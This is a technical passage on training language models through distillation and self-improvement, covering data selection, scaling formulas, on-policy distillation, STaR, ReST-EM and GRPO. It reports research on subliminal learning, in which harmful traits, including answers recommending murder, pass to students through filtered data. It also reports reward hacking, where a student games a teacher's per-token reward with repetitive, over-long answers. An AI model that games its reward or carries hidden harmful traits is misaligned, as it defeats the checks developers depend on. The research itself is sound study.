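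Training on the selected traces took 7 GPU-hours, against 394 for the full set. Gemini still had to write all 59,000 traces before the selection, so the teacher's compute didn't fall. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) likewise trained on a small set, reaching 57.1% on AIME with 817 problems, but they started from a pool of tens of millions and ran strong reasoning models on the candidates to find the hard ones.

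Both teams think that the student had already learned the mathematics in pretraining and that the examples showed it how to use that knowledge at length. Ye and colleagues say that a few examples suffice only where pretraining has covered the subject thoroughly. They point out that Llama 2 trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone.

The results for smaller students fit that condition. Bespoke Labs distilled 17,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on them scored 63.3% on the 2024 AIME, and a 7-billion-parameter student scored 14.3%. The smaller student's score rose with each later dataset from the OpenThoughts project, to 29.3% with 114,000 examples, 60.7% with a million and 69.0% with OpenThoughts 3. Better questions and a better teacher account for part of this, especially in the last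 step, where the dataset hardly grew. But Guha and colleagues also kept the recipe fixed while increasing the data from 316 examples to 31,600, and scores rose throughout. The same 7-billion-parameter model also scored higher when trained on their data than on the small selected sets. So a thousand examples can bring out what a large model knows, but a small model keeps improving with far more. How many more is uncertain, and Thinking Machines Lab's estimate for one target score extrapolates from 400,000 prompts to 2 million.

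Distillation can work even when a surprisingly large share of the teacher's answers are wrong. In *s1*, an automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the 1,000 selected traces, and Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the rest to teach the process of reasoning. Guha and colleagues tried several ways of removing bad answers, and none clearly beat training on everything. For mathematics, keeping only answers that a GPT model had verified gave an average score of 40.0, compared with 41.6 for a random selection of the same size. A solution to 17 × 6 + 4 with the right multiplication but the wrong final addition still contains mostly good steps, and the text loss trains the student on every step.

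### Style without accuracy

Early distillation from ChatGPT had a worse reputation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers rated some 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

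On tests of knowledge and coding, the same models were no better than their base models and sometimes worse. One prompt asked how a family of reinforcement learning methods improves on an older one. The student copied ChatGPT's format, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content wrong throughout. A crowd worker without the relevant training would probably not notice the errors. Training on more conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

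In a narrower experiment, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of one benchmark. A student trained on these came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that benchmark. The researchers concluded that imitation improves performance on what the data covers, and that covering everything would take an enormous dataset.

Training on reasoning traces improved the results but did less to change this conclusion. ChatGPT's conversations mostly gave only the finished answer, whereas Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 showed users long traces, so a student could also copy the steps leading to the answer. The gains now appear on tests with definite answers, where a confident tone doesn't raise the score. But the training data concentrates on mathematics, code and science, which the tests also measure, so these successes resemble the narrow experiment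 of 2023. The base models have also improved greatly since then. Nobody has shown that a million mathematics traces would give a small model ChatGPT's breadth of knowledge.

Many closed models now hide their traces and return a brief solution, which removes much of what made the newer data useful. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) tried to recover the missing steps by asking the teacher for them. The teacher first gives a short solution, and is then prompted separately for each step to derive it from the problem, check it and correct it if necessary. Suppose the problem is √((x − 1)²) = 2 and the teacher answers x = 3. Asking it to derive the step afresh and consider every case can produce the other solution, x = −1, whereas asking it to explain its answer may only confirm that 3 works. The longer solutions then serve as ordinary SFT data.

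Yu and colleagues tested their method with two teachers, two students and four mathematics and code benchmarks, and it beat three earlier methods in 14 of the 16 combinations. The method never used the hidden reasoning traces of the teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. This makes hiding a teacher's reasoning a weaker defence against distillation, although each training example requires several queries.

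### When distillation saves compute

Busbridge and colleagues worked out when distillation is a good use of computing power. Their study concerns pretraining. The student reads ordinary web text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

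L_S = L_T + (1 / L_T^c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's average loss on new text, and L_T is the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by normal pretraining on D tokens. The other symbols are constants fitted to the experiments. The formula predicts the student's loss to within about 1%, even for students stronger than those used to fit it.

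The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger and sees more data, which brings the student's loss closer to the teacher's. The teacher's size and training data enter the formula only through its loss, L_T, so a small teacher trained for longer can replace a large one with the same loss.

Distillation uses compute to run the teacher as well as to train the student. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much compute as running the model on it, and the compute for running a model grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. Suppose the teacher is five times the student's size, and running the student on one token takes 1 unit of compute. Each token then takes 3 units to train the student and 5 to run the teacher. With the same compute, normal pretraining could train the student on about 2.7 times as many tokens. If the teacher doesn't exist yet, training it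 takes additional compute.

With these costs included, distillation beats normal pretraining only when the student's compute or data stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. The teacher must also already exist or have other uses, such as serving customers or training many students. If a developer has to train a teacher solely for one student, normal pretraining always gives a better student. With enough data, normal pretraining also catches up with distillation even if the teacher's costs are ignored, because the text alone can then bring the student to the lowest loss possible for its size.

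In post-training, the teacher usually exists already, and another company may have paid for it, so the second condition is easy to meet. The threshold doesn't apply, because it comes from comparing training on a teacher's probabilities with training on more web text, while the alternatives to a teacher in post-training are human judgements and automatic checks. A model with a lower loss on web text also doesn't necessarily solve more problems.

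### Why the strongest teacher may not be the best

The formula also allows for the capacity gap, the finding that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. As the teacher improves, the first term, L_T, falls, but the second term grows because the teacher is harder for the student to match. Past some point, the second term grows by more than L_T falls, and the student gets worse.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, looked for that point in small models. They cut down GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and distilled each original into its reduced version. For a student of fixed size, quality rose with the teacher's size, levelled off and then fell. The best teacher was consistently about 2.5 times as large as the student. They then distilled two Llama 2 models into students of 3 billion parameters.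 The student of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.5 on DROP, a reading test, and the student of the 13-billion-parameter model scored 18.9.

Busbridge and colleagues think the cause is a difference in learning ability, which depends only partly on size. If so, the factor of 2.5 would hold for teachers trained with the usual ratio of data to parameters, but not for a small teacher trained for unusually long. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap may matter less when the student copies text, because a single written answer contains much less detail than the teacher's full probabilities.

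Guha and colleagues compared teachers for text distillation. They had three reasoning models answer the same questions, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 answers in each run.

| Teacher | Student's average, code questions | Student's average, mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 beats QwQ-32B on several of the benchmarks, including by 9 points on a coding test, 8 on a science test and 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. Yet QwQ-32B was the better teacher on average. There were exceptions, such as the better coding scores of students that learned mathematics from DeepSeek-R1. Size doesn't fully explain these results. DeepSeek-R1 is about twenty times as large as QwQ-32B, which suggests a capacity gap, but the much smaller Phi-4-reasoning-plus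 was by far the worst teacher. It has 14 billion parameters, twice as many as the student and close to the ratio that Zhang and colleagues recommend. Something about how a model writes its reasoning must matter too, and Guha and colleagues don't identify it. For now the practical way to choose a teacher is to train a few small students and test them.

### Errors on long answers

A student trained only on the teacher's text is not trained to continue its own, a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias. In the worst case, errors grow with the square of the answer's length. Going from Alpaca's 190 tokens to the 8,300 of OpenThoughts 3 would then multiply the expected error by about 1,900, compared with 43 if errors grew in proportion to length.

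Models trained on long traces fail much less badly than the bound predicts, partly because the bound is only an analogy for language models. The traces probably also help, because reasoning models often backtrack after making a mistake, so their text includes examples of recovery.

*s1* gives an example in which the student counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to answer. When Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and added the word "Wait", the model reread the question and found three. Adding "Wait" repeatedly raised the AIME score from 50% to 57%. The gain then levelled off, and blocking the marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops. The student had learned to recover from some of its own errors, but the teacher's text had not shown it how to escape the loops it produced itself.

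### Traits the text doesn't show

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. They published the full results in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

In the main experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, instructed to love owls and then asked to continue lists of numbers. Every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers was discarded, and 10,000 were kept. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on these answers and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

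More serious traits spread in the same way. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Cloud and colleagues had such a model produce numbers, then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers. They repeated the test with reasoning traces for school mathematics problems, removing every wrong answer and every trace that another model flagged as suspicious. The student still gave harmful answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder.

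The student generally had to start from the same model as the teacher. Nothing transferred from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5-7B. There was transfer in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which an OpenAI developer has said share their starting weights. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt, without training it on them, had no effect. Both failures are evidence against a hidden code in the numbers that any model could read.

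Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that suggests why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. On any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about J × Δ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step moves its weights in the direction Jᵀ × J × Δ. The inner product of that direction with Δ is the squared length of J × Δ, which can't be negative. So whatever the inputs are, the step generally moves the student towards the teacher and never away from it. The theorem covers only one small step from identical weights, and doesn't predict how large the effect will be after full training or which traits will appear.

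A later paper, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B but found it weaker in Google's Gemma 3 and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B. In Qwen, training on number lists from a teacher that admired Donald Trump raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned him from 0.06% to 78%. Chess moves carried traits less well than numbers, and training lowered the student's preference for a few animals. When the trait was a love of pandas, a simple classifier could barely distinguish the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones.

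Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed subliminal learning to the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small set of added ones. In their experiments on Qwen and Gemma, the effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions given with the question. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training. With no system prompt, the figure was 13%, not far above the 9% before training.

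Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then found the effect when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model instead of using LoRA. It also appeared between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, which contradicts the earlier belief that a shared origin is necessary. But transfer between unrelated models was much weaker. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, by a median of 35 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19% of students did, and the median was 0.8 points. These were tiny base models, so the results may not hold for the models that companies deploy.

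*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) tests whether students acquire a teacher's preference or just its interest in the topic. It uses a Qwen model that handles images as well as text, adding teachers that hate owls and teachers that only think about them. If all the teachers made the student talk about owls more, the student would have learned the topic and not the attitude.

Developers face the greatest risk when they distil within one family of models, which is also where matching probabilities works best. Filtering the text offers little protection, since the filtered data in these experiments already looked harmless. Tang and colleagues also found that traits passed more consistently, and with less training, when the student matched the teacher's probabilities on text written entirely by the student than when it copied numbers the teacher had written.

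## Distillation on the student's own answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token. This gives the student practice with its own mistakes, which training on the teacher's finished answers does not.

### One training step

The student first writes an answer to a prompt, just as it would for a user. The teacher then processes that text and computes, at each position, the probability it would have given to the token the student chose. With T for the teacher's probability and S for the student's, the reward for each token is:

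Reward = log T(token) − log S(token)

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and on everything the student has written so far. Suppose the student, working on 17 × 6 + 4, begins with these four tokens:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17×6 | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| = | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 92 | 0.40 | 0.004 | −4.61 |
| . | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.10 |

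The update makes "92" much less likely at that point and barely changes the other three tokens. The full stop gets a small positive reward even though the statement is false, because the teacher scores it as a continuation of "17×6 = 92", where a full stop is reasonable. A single reward for the whole wrong answer would have made all four tokens less likely, including the two correct ones at the start.

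Training lowers this loss:

Loss = average over the student's answers of the sum over tokens of [ log S(token) − log T(token) ]

This is the reverse KL divergence, estimated from one token at a time. Suppose the student's only other option at the third position was "102", with a probability of 0.60 against the teacher's 0.996. Writing "102" would have earned a reward of +0.51. The average reward at that position is 0.4 × (−4.61) + 0.6 × 0.51, or −1.54, and the reverse KL is the negative of this, 1.54. Developers can also compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary, or over the student's few most likely tokens, but this takes more memory. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that using a single sampled token worked about as well as using the 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens.

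As a simplification, the usual update credits each token only with its own reward, so it doesn't penalize the token "92" for any problems it causes later in the answer.

Two papers from June 2023 introduced the method for language models. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues proposed reverse KL to avoid the implausible text that forward KL can produce. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed generalised knowledge distillation, which lets the developer choose the divergence and the share of training text that the student writes. They used a 3-billion-parameter T5 model to teach students of 77 to 800 million parameters. When the students wrote all the training text, they improved 2.1 times as much on summarising as with the older distillation methods, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.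 The best divergence varied by task. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the idea of correcting a learner's own attempts to DAgger, an older algorithm for training agents by demonstration.

### What a score on every token adds

The teacher's scores show where an answer went wrong, which a single pass or fail mark does not. If all eight of a student's rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the average and GRPO provides no learning signal, but the teacher's scores still separate good steps from bad ones. Thinking Machines Lab reports that this kind of distillation matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tests at a fraction of the cost.

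The teacher doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) had each teacher attempt mathematics problems four times, then built one training set of 25,000 problems it always solved and another of 25,000 it never solved. Students trained on the two sets reached nearly the same accuracy. The researchers conclude that the student learns how the teacher reasons rather than its answers to particular problems.

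However, the scores measure agreement with the teacher, which can be harmful. One teacher in the same study, JustRL-1.5B, was good at mathematics but worse than its student at science. Distilling from it lowered the student's score on a science test, whether the training prompts were about science or mathematics.

LMSYS (2026) tested the teacher's signal alone, with the reward for solving the task set to zero. The student learned to reason more briefly, as its teacher did, and performed as well as before.

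Because the teacher can only score what the student writes, the method may be better at making good answers frequent than at introducing new ones. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, sampled 256 answers to each problem from three years of AIME, before and after training. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the success rate rose on 91% of the problems the initial student could already solve, by an average of 22.6 points. The researchers found no problem that only the trained student could solve, after drawing 768 more answers from the initial student for each apparent exception and checking the solutions by hand. The students had 1.5 billion parameters, and more sampling or another domain might give a different result. The finding still suggests training on teacher-written answers first, since those can contain methods the student would never try.

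### Whether the student must write the text

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, a September 2026 study from Cambridge, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar separately varied factors that most comparisons of on-policy and off-policy training change together. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a game of reaching a target number with arithmetic. The training text came from either the teacher or the student, and they used both directions of KL and two learning rates (how far each update moves the weights), training three students for every combination.

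The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% in every configuration, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

The formulas for the updates explain much of this. These are the slopes of the two losses with respect to the student's raw score for word w, before conversion to a probability:

Forward KL: S(w) − T(w)

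Reverse KL: S(w) × [ log( S(w) / T(w) ) − reverse KL ]

Forward KL's push on a word's score always lies between −1 and 1. Reverse KL's push shrinks to almost nothing for a word the student has stopped using, and can become very large when the student gives a high probability to a word the teacher gives almost none. The settled student in the boiler example gives "fix" a probability of 0.01, against the teacher's 0.49. Forward KL pushes the score for "fix" up with a strength of 0.48, and reverse KL with only 0.045. Reverse KL therefore depends far more on who wrote the training text, and in the experiments it did better on the student's.

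Here the learning rate affected how much the model forgot much more than the source of the training text did, although on-policy training has a reputation for protecting what a model already knows. Whichever model had written the text, average scores on seven unrelated tests moved by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one.

Student-written text did help by 10 to 15% on a harder version of Countdown that the students had not trained on. But this lead didn't reliably last after 300 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the strongest final models had started from teacher-written text. In another test, where the teacher reasoned in Spanish, only the combination of student-written text and reverse KL kept the student answering mostly in English.

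The study's evidence is weakest for long answers, where the argument for on-policy training is strongest because errors should compound. The teacher's answers in the main experiments averaged 94 to 135 tokens, while reasoning models write thousands. When Piskorz and colleagues moved to mathematics answers averaging 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL came out ahead at the lower learning rate, but they ran each configuration only once.

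### Reusing stored answers

Even if the student should write the training text, it may not need to keep writing more as it learns. Fresh answers require extra hardware because the teacher has to stay loaded on its own processors throughout training.

*Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) removed that requirement. The method first trains the student on the teacher's answers with SFT. The resulting model writes one answer to each new prompt, and the teacher scores each answer once. Training then reuses the stored scores and recomputes only the student's side of the reward as the student's weights change. An 8-billion-parameter student reached 69.9% on the 2024 AIME in 30 GPU-hours, compared with 68.5% in 120 GPU-hours for the ordinary method. Scores on other mathematics and coding tests were similar or slightly better.

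The stored version works well only if the same teacher supplies both the SFT answers and the later scores. With Qwen3-32B in both roles, the ordinary method reached 68.5%. When QwQ-32B replaced it as the scorer, the ordinary method's result fell to 64.8%, and the stored version's fell by nearly twice as much. Developers often mix teachers without considering this. For example, Thinking Machines Lab started from OpenThoughts 3, whose answers came from QwQ-32B, and then used Qwen3-32B to score.

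Zhao, Fu and colleagues found in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (October 2026) that stored answers are often better than fresh ones. Wu and colleagues had treated them as an approximation that takes less compute. Zhao and Fu's method, Semi-OPD, skips the SFT stage and stores answers from an instruction-tuned student before any distillation. It had higher average accuracy over the course of training than distillation on fresh answers in 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs, with models of 1.5 to 235 billion parameters, and trained up to 11.4 times faster.

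The size of the advantage depended on how similar the two models were at the start. Zhao and colleagues compared the two models' 64 most likely tokens at every position and counted how many appeared in both lists.

| Student and teacher | Tokens shared | Student before | Fresh answers | Stored answers | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 62.5% | 9.0 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
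| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 62.5% | 18.3 | 44.9 | 57.4 | 62.1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 and its mathematics specialist | 89.3% | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions. The first two rows overstate the benefit of storing answers, because the fresh answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long and the stored ones only 4,000. With the same limit for both, stored answers still scored 9.5 and 4.2 points higher.

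Replacing the stored student answers with stored teacher answers made the results worse. This fits the Cambridge finding, since Zhao and colleagues used reverse KL throughout. With that loss, it matters that the student wrote the answers, and they have to be competent but not recent. When the student was a base model, however, fresh answers worked better than stored ones.

### How training goes wrong

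Training on fresh answers can work less well because the student's answers change during training, sometimes for the worse. In the most dramatic failures, they grow until they hit the length limit. Cui and colleagues reproduced this failure with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and the base version of Qwen3-1.7B as the student. By the end of training, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive. The student's accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%.

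The loss fell as smoothly as in a successful run, so it didn't reveal the problem. Cui and colleagues ranked the initial student's answers by the teacher's average reward per token and found that long, repetitive answers scored highest even before training. This is probably because repetition is easy to predict. Once a sentence has appeared five times, both models assign a high probability to a sixth, so their predictions barely differ and the reward is close to zero, while real attempts at a hard step earn negative rewards. This is reward hacking. The teacher acts as the reward model, and even a teacher that writes well can misjudge text it would never write.

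Ignoring answers that hit the length limit raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers then contributed to training. Starting from a student that had already been through SFT avoided the collapse and raised average accuracy to 16.4%. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, however, ignoring the cut-off answers raised accuracy by only half a percentage point.

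A teacher can also fail because it reasons differently from the student. Li, Zuo and colleagues tried two teachers for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. With JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and the teacher. The 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek series scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B but produced no measurable improvement in the student. They then made JustRL-1.5B the student. With either DeepSeek model as its teacher, it fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning, even though the larger one had better test scores than it did.

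In successful runs, the share of likely tokens common to the student and teacher rose from about 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it hardly changed. Distillation seems to work better when both derive from the same model. Li, Kong and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter teacher related to its student in this way produced a much better student than a stronger 14-billion-parameter teacher derived from a different model. The related teacher's influence also spread from mathematics to code and science, which complicates training with several teachers at once.

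The proposed remedies don't always work. Li, Zuo and colleagues fixed a failing run by first training the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers, but Zhao and colleagues got better results from stored answers without that step when the students were already instruction-tuned. Li, Zuo and colleagues also recommend using prompts from the teacher's training, mixed with others to keep the student's answers varied. Li, Kong and colleagues tried prompts from the teacher's training with other teacher-student pairs and saw no substantial difference.

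Long answers are a problem even for well-matched models, because the student's text drifts away from what the teacher would write. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off long student answers at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's continuations were correct 37 percentage points more often than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the gap was 2 points. A teacher that can no longer correct an answer is unlikely to provide a useful training signal for its next token. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. With a limit of 15,000, the student's choices became erratic first at the ends of answers, then earlier in the text.

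Cutting answers short, the obvious fix, removes the later stages of reasoning from training. Zhao and colleagues held the total number of training tokens constant and got lower accuracy from training on the first quarter of each stored answer than from training on whole answers. Stored answers partly avoid this problem because they are usually both complete and shorter than the ones a student writes late in training.

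Reverse KL also gives unstable training signals where the teacher's predictions have high entropy. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* adds forward KL to the loss to counter this.

The last obstacle is that the student and teacher need to share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the student writes "102" as one token and the teacher splits it into "10" and "2", the teacher has no single probability to compare with the student's. Researchers have begun to propose workarounds, but most of the experiments described here stay within related model families, so they provide little evidence about distillation between laboratories.

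### Transferring what reinforcement learning changed

Ordinary distillation pulls a student towards its teacher even when the student is better. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B scores 56.7% on the 2024 AIME and JustRL-1.5B scores 51.3%. When Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) distilled the smaller model into the larger one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, the larger model's score fell to about 50%.

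JustRL-1.5B had nevertheless learned something, having scored 28.5% before reinforcement learning. Direct On-Policy Distillation, which the same researchers published in July 2026, tries to transfer only that improvement. It compares the weak model W with itself, before and after:

Reward = log W_after(token) − log W_before(token)

The student still writes the text, and a KL penalty of strength α keeps it near its own starting point, S₀. For a whole answer y, the ideal result is:

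P*(y) = S₀(y) × ( W_after(y) / W_before(y) )^(1/α) / Z

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the weak model's probability of "102" from 0.50 to 0.75 and lowered its probability of "92" from 0.50 to 0.25. A stronger student starts at 0.80 and 0.20. Copying the weak model would lower the student's probability of "102" to 0.75. Applying the weak model's change instead, with α at 1, multiplies the student's 0.80 by 1.5 and its 0.20 by 0.5, which gives "102" a probability of 0.92 after rescaling.

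The justification is the identity behind direct preference optimisation (DPO), which links the exact solution's probabilities to the reward. Feng and colleagues use it to recover the reward from two sets of weights. Training only approximates that solution in practice, so the recovered reward is also approximate.

With the change from JustRL-1.5B, all three students improved on the 2024 AIME, including the two that were already better than JustRL:

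| Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% |

The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs, not counting the reinforcement learning that produced JustRL, which a fairer comparison would include. Feng and colleagues ran 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which took 160 hours on 32 GPUs, and then transferred the change to the 7-billion-parameter model. Running the same number of steps directly on the larger model took 320 hours and gave a lower score. Transferring the change therefore saves about half the time for one student, and more if several students reuse it.

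The method doesn't need the two models to assign high probability to the same tokens, but its training signal can still be unreliable. If the KL penalty is too weak, the student drifts into text to which both versions of the weak model assign tiny probabilities, and the ratio between them is mostly noise. If the penalty is too strong, the student can't learn the change at all. The best setting differed between pairs of models, so Feng and colleagues adjust it during training. Longer answers again caused problems. Students trained on answers of up to 6,000 tokens moved further in the weak model's direction than those limited to 2,000, and scored lower, at 45.6% against 48.8%.

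## Self-improvement: training on the model's own checked answers

Distillation always needs a teacher that is better than the student in some respect. Self-improvement replaces the teacher with a check on the model's own answers. The model samples several answers to each prompt, the check picks out the good ones, and training makes those more likely. The improved model then starts the next round. New information about the task can enter this loop only through the prompts and the check. The check adds a lot if it uses an answer key but almost none if the model grades its own work.

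People may have written the problems, answer key and software tests used in self-improvement methods, as well as much of the base model's pretraining data. When researchers say that these methods need no human data, as they often do, they usually mean that nobody wrote example solutions or compared answers for the later rounds.

### Filtering against an answer key

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, and 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They put ten worked examples in the prompt so that the model would write out its reasoning before answering. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned GPT-J on it, and had the fine-tuned model write the next batch. They restarted fine-tuning from the original weights each round to limit overfitting.

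A question the model gets wrong adds no training data, so this loop stalls once the model stops solving new ones. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then deleted the hint and trained on the reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. Accuracy on the matching test, CommonsenseQA, rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, or to 68.8% without the hints. GPT-J trained to answer directly, without reasoning, reached 60.0%. On school word problems, which were much harder for such a small model, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7% after 36 rounds without hints and 10 more with them.

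Comparing a model's response with an answer key checks only the final answer. A model that guesses among five options is right a fifth of the time, so 1,000 guesses would add about 200 pieces of worthless reasoning to the training set.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran a similar loop on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models and called it ReST-EM. They used 7,500 competition mathematics problems with answers and 2,342 introductory programming problems with test cases. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. They kept at most ten correct ones per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. Without that cap, if a share p of the model's answers to a problem pass, the ideal result of one round is:

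P_new(y) = P_old(y) / p if answer y passes, and 0 if it fails

Suppose the model solves a problem 30% of the time, and 6% of all its answers use one particular correct method. After an ideal round of training, that method would account for 20% of its answers, because the failures disappear and the correct methods keep their relative proportions. In practice the model fits the filtered data only roughly, and the value of the training depends on how far the improvement carries over to new problems.

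Three rounds brought the largest PaLM 2 model to 41.9% on the mathematics test. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain from repeating the loop. On programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and test scores fell in the second while training scores kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect the model overfit the small set of problems.

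They also compared training on the model's own solutions with training on human ones, using one solution from each source for each of about 5,000 mathematics problems. The model learned more from its own solutions, perhaps because they were closer to what it would write. But a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more through distillation from the larger model's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the training problems.

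The two teams disagree about how to get solutions to hard problems. Zelikman and colleagues preferred giving the model hints, because sampling more varied answers produced too many right answers with bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues found the same problem with hints in early tests, so they preferred sampling. Their model, PaLM 2, is far more capable than Zelikman's GPT-J, which may explain why varied sampling worked for them.

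Filtering may also harm a model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its chance of being right. Accuracy scores don't measure this. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main baseline, describes STaR as often harming calibration. A training set made up only of successes presumably does little to teach the model to express doubt.

Neither method needs human solutions beyond the worked examples in the prompt. But Singh and colleagues point out that each new task still needs a fair number of problems, which people would have to collect, and a way to score the answers.

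### Reinforcement learning against a group average

Filtering discards failed answers, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also learns from them. With GRPO, the model writes a group of G answers to one prompt, a program gives each a reward r, and each answer's advantage A determines how strongly training pushes it up or down:

A = ( r − average reward of the group ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

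Suppose the model writes eight solutions to 17 × 6 + 4 and two of them reach 106. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives:

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
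|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When the answers in a group all fail or all succeed, the numerator is zero for each answer, so the group provides no training signal. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

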